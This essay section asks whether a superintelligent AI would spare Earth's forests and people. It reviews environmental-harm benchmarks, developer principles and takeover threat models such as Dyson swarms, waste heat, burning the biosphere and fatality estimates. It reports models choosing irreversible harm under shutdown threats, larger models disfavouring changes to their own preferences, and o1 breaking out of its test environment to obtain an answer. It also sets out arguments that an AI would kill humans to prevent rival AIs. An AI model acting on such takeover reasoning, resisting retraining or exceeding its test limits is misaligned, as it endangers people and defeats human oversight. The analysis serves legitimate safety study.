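Researchers have studied how AI models treat ecosystems less than how they treat animals. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a broad collection of AI safety tests, notes that systematic testing of models' environmental decisions "remains limited". The test closest to the spruce question is in *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026). Northen and Wang gave models operational decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a quick gain and another could benefit people, nature and the AI together. They started with neutral instructions, then increased the pressure to choose the harmful option with instructions that made a single business measure the only goal, threatened to shut the model down or told it to ignore side effects.

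In the 22 scenarios where irreversible harm was an option, an open model called Qwen3-30B never chose it without pressure, but did so in 77 per cent of them at the highest level of pressure. Northen and Wang then trained copies of the model on a small collection of texts about outcomes that are good for people, nature and AI, many of them adapted from World Bank project evaluations. At the highest pressure, the copy with the lightest training chose irreversible harm in only 4.5 per cent of the scenarios. The copy with the heaviest training did worse, at 32 per cent. The researchers didn't expect this and don't know why it happened.

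An AI that protected everything alive might refuse to treat a disease or control crop pests, so a further check covered organisms that people want to be rid of. The original model and all three trained copies went ahead in all 16 cases where going ahead was right, including cases involving pests and pathogens. In this small test, at least, the models distinguished between a forest and the organisms that attack crops roughly as people do.

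Northen and Wang also tested 21 commercial and open models. The share of harmful choices, averaged over the levels of pressure, ranged from zero for two leading models to about 93 per cent. The researchers concluded that most leading models express concern for nature but abandon it under pressure. However, only 11 of the 21 models gave usable ratings of their own concern. Six of those acted against their ratings, and five acted consistently with them.

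There are other reasons for caution. Northen and Wang keep their scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for others to judge whether the answers scored as right are correct. Rerunning the original Qwen model with a newer version of the same software lowered its average from 25 to about 20 per cent, a change nearly as large as some of the differences between the trained copies. Claude models were among the best performers, but they also helped write the scenarios and training texts, which the researchers acknowledge may have given them an advantage.

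The same group's earlier paper, *Bioalignment* (2026), found that models favoured synthetic over biological solutions to problems in energy, materials, manufacturing and computing. A little extra training shifted two models towards biological solutions. Valuing nature as a source of ideas is a weak reason to preserve it, because a superintelligence could finish learning from spruces long before it had any reason to care whether they survived.

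### What developers try to instil

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of principles and wanted to teach its models why they should act in certain ways. In the resulting document, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic hopes that Claude will be helpful while being "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". When an action might do harm, Claude is meant to weigh the welfare of non-human beings, among other things. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect what it has inherited and cannot replace, including in the natural world, and not to remake such things casually.

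That last request resembles the respect for an ancient redwood that Carlsmith described in *On green*, and Carlsmith helped write the constitution. The request allows changes to nature after careful thought, so a Claude that followed it could side with either Pearce or Leopold about wolves.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which refers to the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under that mission, a forest matters at least as far as people benefit from it or want it kept. OpenAI launched Astra as its most aligned model, citing a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. Staying within a task would not protect a forest that a model had been told to cut down.

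Tse and colleagues argued in 2025 that the main techniques for aligning models, including training on written principles, fail to take animals into account. Anthropic's constitution partly addresses this criticism, but a written aim doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

The results for Claude are mixed. Opus 4.8 drove over only 0.6 per cent of the animals when moral conduct counted. It also came first in the travel experiment, although its score was no better than chance. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before the constitution, drove over nearly every animal when nobody mentioned morality. Researchers could measure the constitution's effect by comparing two models trained identically except that only one learned from it.

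### Would a much more capable model behave the same way?

Greater ability has not reliably made models kinder to animals. In the tractor game, models with greater general ability did not consistently kill fewer animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no consistent improvement in moral judgements either, and successive versions of Gemini condemned fewer of the speciesist statements. Extra reasoning helped Haiku and Sonnet spare more animals, but only after they were told that moral conduct counted.

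Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger the model, the less it favoured futures in which its own preferences had changed, and this trend could matter more. They measured stated preferences in models that are now old, and did not find the models resisting retraining. But if the trend continued in systems able to resist retraining, developers might have to get a model's attitude to nature right before it gained that ability.

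Developers can still retrain their models, and small changes to training or instructions have had large effects on how models treat animals and ecosystems. If people stay in control, they could therefore tell an AI to protect a forest and train it to keep doing so under pressure. The same sensitivity makes it harder to rely on an AI to protect a forest unasked.

The experiments also share a weakness with the spruces as evidence, because both show only choices made from limited options. A model on the simulated farm could spare a pig or run it over, but it couldn't replace the pig with something it liked better or grow corn without a field. Yudkowsky objected to the human record because people have not yet had the options that would test them, and these models have had far fewer options than people.

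## What would it cost a superintelligence to leave Earth's biosphere alone?

Most models on the simulated farm drove over animals to save about 1 per cent of a tank of fuel when nobody mentioned morality. A superintelligence that had spread through the solar system would give up a far smaller share of its resources by leaving the Earth as it is. Some people take comfort from this, arguing that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for one small planet and its forests.

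### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines about equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc of that sphere with a radius *R* of 6,371 kilometres. The disc's area is π*R*² and the sphere's is 4π*d*², so the Earth intercepts *R*²/(4*d*²) of the light, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion.

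An AI that wanted the rest of the Sun's light could build a Dyson swarm, a shell of collectors around the Sun, and leave a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth. Mercury could supply the material, so the AI would not need the Earth's rock. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun with thin mirrors, and that self-replicating machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years.

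Earth holds a much larger share of some other resources. It has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that ran short of iron or silicon close to the Sun would give up a great deal by leaving it alone. Taking the planet apart would use about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which a complete swarm would collect in roughly a week.

### The man with $170 billion

In 2024 Yudkowsky answered the argument from the size of the solar system by comparing Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault, who controls the luxury goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion, so that share would be $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that is not enough to make him send it to you, and Yudkowsky thought that a similarly small loss would not be enough to make an AI give up Earth's sunlight.

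Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, he and his company pledged 200 million euros to the cathedral, which is about a thousandth of his fortune and nearly three million times $77. He also has a reason to refuse strangers, because giving $77 to everyone alive would take more than $600 billion. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI deciding whether to spare the Earth, since there is only one Earth. Another reader thought there would be other claims on a superintelligence, which might feel it owed more to the earlier AI models that led to it.

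Yudkowsky agreed that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted. His narrower point was that whether Arnault spends it depends on what he wants, and hardly at all on the size of his fortune. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system can't save the Earth from an AI that is completely indifferent to it. But because the solar system is so large, an AI would need to care only very slightly to spare the Earth, and Notre-Dame shows that rich people do pay for things they care about.

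It is hard to think of a service that people could sell to a superintelligence for enough to pay for their sunlight. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth more than the land they live on, and many horses were sent to glue factories once cars had replaced them. Earth's sunlight comes to about 21 megawatts for each person alive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so an AI that could run minds as efficiently could use one person's share to run about a million of them.

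All this assumes that at least one AI wants as much energy as it can get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI to solve ever harder problems, and an AI that gives up easily doesn't solve them. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 searched the network, found a way to control the machine running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. This is good evidence of persistence on a task, but o1 stopped when it had the answer. Yudkowsky's case that an AI would want unlimited energy is mostly theoretical. Still, one such AI would be enough to put the biosphere at risk, unless other AIs prevented it from expanding.

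### A swarm with no gap

If an AI completely enclosed the Sun, photosynthesis on Earth would stop for lack of light. How cold the Earth became would depend on what the AI did with the energy. The collectors around the Sun would warm up and give off infrared, and if they radiated all the Sun's energy evenly in every direction, the Earth would stay fairly warm in the dark. If the AI pointed its waste heat away from the Earth, the planet would have almost no heat except from its own interior. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the part that comes from radioactive rock at about 0.074 watts per square metre. A surface warmed only by that would settle at around −239 °C, cold enough to freeze the air.

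Leaving a gap in the swarm would restore daylight, but the Earth would still receive infrared from the rest of the swarm. That infrared would add as much energy as the sunlight, making the Earth far too hot for forests.

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet but also send heat back inwards. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effect of a sphere built from solar cells. A complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also considered a partial sphere at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun, built from nearly twice the Moon's mass in silicon. It would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

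Four per cent of the Sun's output is about 800 billion times as much power as people use now, so an AI with huge but limited needs might do no more harm to the climate than people are already doing. An AI that wanted the other 96 per cent could probably still spare the Earth by shading it or aiming the swarm's waste heat elsewhere. But it would then have to design the whole swarm to protect the Earth, not just give up the light that passes through a gap, and an AI that didn't care about the Earth would not do that.

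### Heat from industry on Earth

An AI would probably build a great deal on Earth before it could enclose the Sun, and its machines would give off heat. Nearly all the energy people use also ends up as heat. This waste heat has little effect on the climate at present. It amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* reports that the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Balbi and Lingam use a 2022 figure equivalent to 2.05 × 10¹³ watts, probably because their source counts wind and solar power differently. Both round to 2 × 10¹³ watts.

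Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, or 1.73 × 10¹⁷ watts across Earth's disc. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 6,400 times the power people use.

A factor of 6,400 is a smaller margin than it sounds, because it is fewer than 13 doublings. Balbi and Lingam treat the Earth as a simple body that gives off as much energy as it takes in. If *x* is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, the surface temperature, now about 288 degrees above absolute zero, is proportional to the fourth root of 1 + *x*. The table applies their formula to today's energy use. The third column assumes that use keeps growing at its 2025 rate of 1.7 per cent a year.

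| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Years at 1.7% growth | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | about 250 | 0.7 °C |
| 9% | 9.1 | about 375 | 6 °C |
| 72% | 12.2 | about 500 | 42 °C |
| 100% | 12.6 | about 520 | 54 °C |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 °C because ecological models suggest that rapid warming of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse. At about 42 °C of warming, so much water vapour would rise high into the atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans. Their formula leaves out changes in cloud, ice and water vapour, and they expect the real warming to be greater than it predicts. The formula gave 0.36 °C where a detailed climate simulation of industrial regions gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

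People would have centuries to notice the problem, but an AI that doubled its energy use every year would take about 12 years to go from today's level to one at which Earth would lose its oceans. If energy use doubled every week or every month, the range Hanson expected for the economy, the same growth would take at most a year.

Solar power on the ground would add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that light anyway. In the best case, solar panels cause about 30 per cent as much extra warming as a nuclear or fossil plant for the same energy. But they need land, and a forest can't grow under them. Moving industry into space would avoid both problems, and an AI might do that early for its own convenience. If it didn't, it would have little reason to stop expanding industry on Earth before the forests died, since machines can work at temperatures that would kill every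 spruce.

### Taking both

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI indifferent to life would destroy it. The title refers to people, but much of the argument applies to spruces too. Living things contain energy that an AI could burn to think, design or launch probes sooner. Because the universe is expanding, probes that leave earlier can reach more galaxies. The Sun has far more energy than living things do, but Soares argued that the AI would take the energy in the forests as well, as long as it got more than it used to collect it.

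He estimated that burning a square metre of biosphere would yield about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day, but said he was quoting the figure from memory and had not checked it for years.

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry biomass is roughly half carbon, so its total mass is about 1,100 billion tonnes. *Practical and thermodynamic constraints on electromicrobially accelerated CO2 mineralization*, a paper on using microbes to lock up carbon, equates 20 billion tonnes of dry biomass with 300 exajoules, or 15 million joules per kilogram. At that rate, the whole biosphere would yield about 1.65 × 10²² joules. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is 32 million joules per square metre, slightly more than the 29 million that sunlight delivers to the top of the atmosphere in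 an average day.

So the ratio for the planet as a whole is about 1, not 10. On land, where most of the biomass is, it is between 3 and 4. Soares's figure is about right for a well-grown forest with 20 kilograms of dry matter per square metre. A forest would therefore be a better source of energy than most of the planet, which puts spruces at greater risk.

The energy in the biosphere matters most to an AI in its early days. Burning every living thing would release enough energy to cover humanity's present use for about 27 years, which could be very useful to an AI that had just taken over. An AI with a complete swarm would collect the same amount in less than a twenty-thousandth of a second. The forests would then be almost useless as fuel, but they would survive that long only if the AI had left them alone when their energy was more useful.

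Soares also argued that people who have built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. He thought killing them would be easier than watching them forever. In a discussion of the essay, Carl Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human and still use less than a trillionth of its resources. Spruces can't build a rival AI, so an AI that wanted both safety and forests could kill people without destroying the forests.

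Soares also argued that people haven't killed all the cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something they like better. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Many of the horses alive today are kept because people enjoy having them. Soares accepted that an AI would keep humans if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make from them. But he thought that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

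### Christiano's price

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano asked Soares to put numbers on the argument. He guessed that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans. The main drawback of keeping the Earth livable would be a delay while the AI expanded more carefully, which he thought would be closer to a month than a year. Like Balbi and Lingam, he worried about heat and other effects of industry, which he considered more important than a Dyson swarm and easier to imagine.

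His range looks reasonable for a delay of that length. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the part of the universe people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. An AI delayed by a month would then lose about 17 trillionths of what it could eventually have. The loss per month is fairly well known, but the one-month delay is a guess. Christiano thought that someone with Soares's view of how fast an AI could advance should expect a delay of only hours or days, in which case the AI would lose even less by sparing the Earth.

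A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano argued that for an amount this small, an AI's weak preferences would matter more than the resources it gained.

Christiano still put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 per cent if AI took over. He thought the likeliest cause was war between AIs. A few days' delay would matter little to an AI with no rivals for resources, but it could decide a war, so an AI at war might strip the Earth even if it would rather not. A weaker AI might kill people, or threaten to, to be sure of winning. An AI might also have plans for this particular planet, or be too impatient to wait a month. He ranked deaths from pure indifference below these causes.

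Soares thought a single AI would probably gain such a large advantage that any fight would be short. If so, people would be less likely to die in the way Christiano considered most probable.

Greenblatt developed Christiano's side of the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimated that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that, and keeping them only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. So an AI with a very weak wish to keep people alive might put them in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

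A rough comparison of energy supports this order. All human bodies together use about 800 billion watts, around 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if people in shelters used as much energy as everyone uses now, including for farming and heating, they would need only about 1/9,000 of that sunlight. An AI could therefore save the people with far less energy than it would need to save the forests, unless those people asked for the forests and the AI cared what they asked for.

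Even these small fractions could be a lot for an AI to give up in absolute terms. One reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that slightly preferred a world with humans in it might still prefer the extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that makes an agent give up a small share of whatever it has, as many people would even if they became very rich. Christiano's argument works only for this kind of caring, and people don't care about everything this way. Someone may give a tenth of any income to her church but never buy her fifth-favourite fruit, however much money she has.

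Greenblatt estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and would on average kill about half of all people. One of his main inputs was an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or because somebody else might reward it for doing so. A reader who accepted much of his reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Under Greenblatt's reasoning, that lower figure would make extinction the most likely result.

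He also lowered his own estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, from 50 per cent in 2023 to about a third, and later to about 20 per cent. He made these changes because he had thought about the question for longer, as nobody had observed a takeover in the meantime.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about how people would die. He thinks humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as factories spread around them unless an AI took all their power almost instantly. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, what happens to forests in the first few years may depend on the weapons used, because a nuclear war would burn many trees while an engineered virus could kill every human without harming any trees.

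### Would nature outlive people?

In *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, plex (2024) argued that the common picture of forests growing over empty cities is a false comfort if misaligned AI causes human extinction. After a nuclear war or runaway warming, the cause of the disaster would fade and life could recover, but a misaligned AI would remain and use the same sunlight and atoms that living things need. Plex added that planets are an inefficient use of matter, with millions of tons of rock and magma beneath every square metre of usable surface. The figure is correct, since Earth's mass divided by its surface area is about 12 million tonnes per square metre.

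Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about the long-term risks of AI, thought this was plausible but less clear than plex suggested. Many people value conservation, and it might be a fairly simple goal for an AI to pick up, even if it got other human values wrong. He also said that such an AI might kill everyone because it couldn't take power safely while people were alive, but have no wish to destroy nature, since forests wouldn't threaten it.

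When plex asked for the odds that nature would survive if AI killed every human, Cotton-Barratt said about 1 per cent, partly to allow for mistakes in his own picture of the problem. Plex put the chance at less than 0.1 per cent, and Cotton-Barratt was not confident that this was too low. His estimate rose to tens of per cent if AI killed most people but not necessarily all of them.

This jump makes sense because whether people survive is evidence about the AI's motives. Saving people takes fewer resources than saving the biosphere, so an AI that has let everyone die probably had no wish to preserve anything on Earth. If it has kept some people, it either cares about something here or has another reason to hold back, and either could protect forests as well. Greenblatt added in the same discussion that surviving humans with even a few resources could look after some of nature themselves.

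A made-up example shows how the two estimates can both be right. Suppose that of 100 takeovers that kill most people, 60 kill everyone and 40 leave a few alive. If nature survives in 1 per cent of the first group and half of the second, it survives in about 21 cases, and all but about one of those have human survivors. Someone could therefore agree with Cotton-Barratt that nature has a fair chance of surviving a catastrophe that kills most people, and still think it would almost certainly not survive one that kills everyone.

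All these probabilities are judgements, because no AI takeover has happened and no one yet has evidence that could distinguish a chance of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. The figures also depend on what counts as extinction caused by AI. Plex mentioned in a footnote that nature might survive if people used AI to kill one another, because there might be no AI in charge afterwards. If 5 per cent of extinctions caused by AI happened that way and forests survived all of them, the forests' overall chance of survival would be at least 5 per cent, fifty times plex's upper limit.

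## If an AI kept living things for its own purposes, what would it keep?

Christiano and Greenblatt hoped that an AI might care slightly about what people want. Other writers think an AI could protect people and nature without caring about them, because it would have some use for them.

### Uses an AI might have for life

The chemist James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene*, published in 2019, he predicted that electronic beings would design and build themselves and think about 10,000 times as fast as people. He called them cyborgs, although he didn't expect them to contain any flesh. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and Lovelock thought the cyborgs would need plants and other organisms to stop the planet overheating. According to the NZ Herald, he gave the example of a conifer,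 which stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) wrote that people need not be afraid because, "initially at least", the cyborgs would need the whole organic world. He did not expect people to stay in charge. He wrote that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans the way Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants, and suggested that people might do best to think of themselves as pets.

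Elon Musk had another reason for hope when he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023. He wanted to build a "maximally curious" AI, and his theory was that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson broadcast in October 2026, he said he still wanted AI to be curious. He compared people living alongside a superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to the Chinese site Huxiu (2026).

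On 1 December 2026 Musk gave a different reason for an advanced civilisation to keep people. He argued that humans have proved resilient on Earth and could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence turned out to be unreliable, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026).

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that AIs would be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he has also argued that an AI that liked making things simple would love humans because they are so good at simplifying. But in 2017 he told the *Guardian* that robots would pay about as much attention to people as people pay to ants.

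Others expect people and AIs to be useful to each other. Humans could exterminate honeybees but would lose the crops that bees pollinate, so they look after the bees. Someone who understood pollination 12,000 years ago might have predicted this. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people would gladly hire ants to clean awkward places or keep watch, and that the main obstacle is that nobody can talk to ants, a problem people and AIs don't have with each other.

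### Asking what else would do

When Patel imagined an AI that wanted to preserve old forms of life, Yudkowsky took the motive as given and asked, "how do we actually maximize it? What else satisfies it?" In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the supplement to their book, he and Soares say that people usually work backwards, starting with an outcome they would like and then thinking of a reason for an AI to want it.

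An AI that wanted as many organisms as possible that had evolved without a designer would turn the forests, and the people, into food for bacteria. A bacterium weighs about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram, so a tonne of bacteria contains about 10¹⁸ organisms, while a single spruce can weigh a tonne.

If the AI counted cells instead, a tonne of bacteria would still have about a million times as many as a tonne of spruce, which has very roughly a trillion. If it wanted the oldest kinds of life, it would choose bacteria again, and humans would be near the bottom of its list. Spruces would do better with an AI that valued long genomes. Norway spruce has about 20 billion letters of DNA, more than six times as many as a human. But a small fern from New Caledonia, *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, has about 160 billion, and an AI could make longer strands of DNA in a laboratory without growing a fern.

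It is hard to think of a simple measure on which ordinary spruces or free human beings would score highest, because the people who suggest these measures want spruces and humans for other reasons, so Goodhart's law applies here too.

Even if humans were the most efficient way to serve an AI's purposes, the AI would still have to decide which humans to keep and how to house them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values an unusual kind of symmetry found in humans. It could get more of this symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones wherever that took the fewest resources.

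Yudkowsky and Soares give hens as a real example. Farmers have no cheaper way to make eggs than to keep hens, but most hens live crowded in factory farms. Meat chickens have changed even more. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds were more than four times as heavy. Wanting eggs would never have led farms to treat chickens better. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some farms do so because other people care about chickens and put pressure on the farms.

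### What would satisfy curiosity?

Scott Alexander replied to Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that many biologists study fruit flies out of curiosity, and that it "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find misery as interesting as happiness and make half of humanity miserable for comparison. It might also learn all it wanted to know about happy people and move on, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats. Or it could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and study the rest in simulation.

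Musk compares humanity with what is already in the solar system. An AI could also compare humanity with anything it could make from the same atoms. Alexander wondered whether an AI that had studied humans for a thousand years might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

A curious AI could store much of what it wanted to know about spruces in very little space. At two bits per letter of DNA, the whole Norway spruce genome would fit into five gigabytes, a small part of an ordinary memory stick. Even botanists, who care more about plants than most people do, carry out some of their research on dried specimens, and have collected nearly 400 million of them. But a genome does not record the fungi on a tree's roots or the history of a forest, and nobody can yet grow a forest from stored data. An AI with today's tools would therefore have good reason to leave the living trees standing,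 though that reason would weaken as its tools improved.

Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity suggests how long the interest might last. Since about 1990 he has studied agents that get a reward whenever they learn to describe their observations more briefly. If the old description takes *L*₁ bits and the new one takes *L*₂, the reward is *L*₁ − *L*₂. A description of random noise cannot be shortened, so such an agent soon loses interest in it. This addresses one of Alexander's worries, that an AI might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex.

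However, the total reward from any fixed set of observations is limited. Suppose an AI at first needs a billion bits to describe its observations of a spruce forest, and the shortest possible description takes 100 million. It can get at most 900 million bits of reward from them. The living forest would supply new observations, but the AI would gain less from them as it got better at predicting the forest.

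A better argument for lasting curiosity is that history is irreplaceable. Humans are the only known example of an evolved species that builds thinking machines. An AI that expected to meet aliens one day might keep returning to the human case, and it could not recreate evidence it had destroyed. But this is a reason to preserve evidence, which might not require living people, because sufficiently detailed records of one generation could supply most of it.

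Alexander also doubted that anyone could give an AI the right sort of curiosity. If developers rewarded an AI for exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, it might learn to want to know exactly where every atom in the solar system is, which would be easiest if it emptied the solar system. He thought an AI that follows orders would be safer, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. He still admired Musk's aim, and objected only to making it the whole plan.

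### What would keep the planet cool?

Lovelock himself suggested an alternative to forests. In *James Lovelock*, a 2019 interview in BBC Science Focus, he said the cyborgs might put up "reflective mirrors" to keep out some of the Sun's heat. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel designed a scheme to cut the sunlight reaching Earth by 1.8 per cent with trillions of small, thin screens in space. The screens would have a combined mass of about 20 million tonnes, less than a fifty-thousandth of the dry weight of everything alive. The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years, so a shade of this size could offset nearly 200 million years of brightening if somebody kept replacing the screens.

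An AI might cut down spruces before the screens were ready. A conifer may be cooler than a slate roof, but it is dark, and northern forests absorb sunlight that open snow would reflect. In *Combined climate and carbon-cycle effects of large-scale deforestation* (2007), Govindasamy Bala and colleagues simulated clearing forests at different latitudes. Clearing tropical forests warmed the simulated planet, but clearing northern ones cooled it, even after the team counted the carbon dioxide that the lost trees would have stored. The result comes from one climate model, and northern forests may cool the air in ways the model left out. If the result is right, an AI that kept trees for cooling would protect the Amazon but cut down the spruces.

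Lovelock's reason for keeping people is weaker still. He told BBC Science Focus that humans' contribution to the Gaia system is "more on the intelligence level", but his cyborgs would be more intelligent than humans. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, also finds no reason the climate would need humans, and suggests that the cyborgs might keep them out of nostalgia or a sense of humour.

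Lovelock's promise always covered only the early period. In *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Powell (2019) explains that the AIs would eventually remake the planet to suit synthetic life, which could well be deadly for people. Lovelock was cheerful about this and regarded the cyborgs as humanity's offspring.

### Bees and horses

Being useful to people has helped bees less than the comparison suggests. People keep roughly 100 million hives, but nearly all contain honeybees, and there are about 20,000 other species of bee. Some wild bumblebees have declined, probably in part because they caught diseases from commercially bred ones. Even honeybees can be replaced. Californian almond growers rent more than two million hives each spring, but some now plant trees that can fertilise themselves and need few bees or none.

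Those who expect mutual benefit argue that a more capable AI would be better at cooperating with people as well as at killing them, so greater ability is no reason to expect the worse outcome. But greater ability also makes it easier to do without people. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chess, where a human and a program together now do worse than the program alone. Grace is right that people could talk to an AI, but they would still have to offer it something it could not get more easily elsewhere.

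In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that more than 80 per cent of the horse population disappeared after a peak around 1910. American figures support them, although the peak came a few years later. The number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million to 3 million, or by 88 per cent, even though horses could do all their old jobs as well in 1960 as in 1910. If the human population fell by the same percentage, there would be over seven billion fewer people.

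The decline in horses took about 45 years, longer than most horses live, so owners could have brought much of it about without slaughter, by breeding fewer foals. In practice they bred fewer foals and also sent many horses to the slaughterhouse. An AI that had no further use for people might also let their numbers dwindle over a few generations, if it had a reason to be patient.

The number of horses in America has since recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that there were 6.65 million in 2023. The increase is partly due to broader counting, because the 1960 figure covered only farms. But most of these horses are for riding, racing and showing, so people who no longer needed horses paid to have them anyway. Worldwide there are still about 60 million horses, roughly as many as in 1961, and many belong to farmers and carters who can't afford a machine.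 So horses have survived where machines were too expensive or where people liked horses. The expense of replacing people would not protect them from a superintelligence for long, and Yudkowsky and Soares think even fewer horses would be left if someone had invented an artificial one that was more fun to ride.

Musk's idea of humans as a safeguard holds up better than his idea about curiosity. A backup is useless if it fails along with the thing it is meant to replace, so an AI that wanted humans as a backup would need people who could feed and govern themselves without it. Those people would need farmland and at least some working ecosystems. But a few thousand people in a well-chosen valley might be enough, and a second AI of a different design might also serve as the backup. People who could rebuild civilisation could also build a rival AI, which Soares considered a reason for an AI to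 kill them.

### When enough is enough

Yudkowsky's test assumes that an AI would pursue its motive as far as it could, but people often don't pursue theirs that far. Someone who wants a spruce by the gate plants one and stops. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means searching only until you find an option that is good enough. An AI that wanted a million living spruces would already have far more than that, and would have no reason to replace any of them with bacteria.

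Current AI systems often behave this way on a task. For example, the o1 model that took over the machine running its test stopped once it had the answer. But Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a modest target can have extreme results, because an AI might never be quite certain it had reached the target and might keep using resources to check. An AI trying to make sure it had its million spruces might fence off the forests and remove everyone who could cut the trees down.

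A weak motive can also be enough for an AI to spend some resources on living things, if it has several motives and each additional unit of resources spent on one is worth less than the last. Suppose a wish to keep living things has a weight of 0.001, everything else the AI wants has a weight of 0.999, and *x* is the share of resources that goes to living things. If every unit is worth as much as the one before, the AI maximises 0.001*x* + 0.999(1 − *x*), and the best value of *x* is zero. If returns diminish logarithmically, a standard assumption, it maximises 0.001 ln *x* + 0.999 ln(1 − *x*), and the best value is 0.001.

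One-thousandth of a solar system would be a very generous budget. Measured in sunlight, it is about two million times what the Earth receives. But the AI would still use it for whatever satisfied its wish best, and if it wanted as many organisms as possible, it would keep a great many bacteria. Diminishing returns can therefore lead an AI to set resources aside for living things without leading it to keep forests.

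An actual forest would be safer with an AI that wanted to keep that particular forest, rather than forests in general. The Louvre sells copies of the *Mona Lisa* but would not exchange the original for a better painting. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some horses survived the arrival of the car because their owners loved those particular horses. Cohen wanted to keep All Souls out of the same kind of attachment. An AI curious about its own origins might become attached to the real places and people it came from, and would then not accept a simulation as a substitute.

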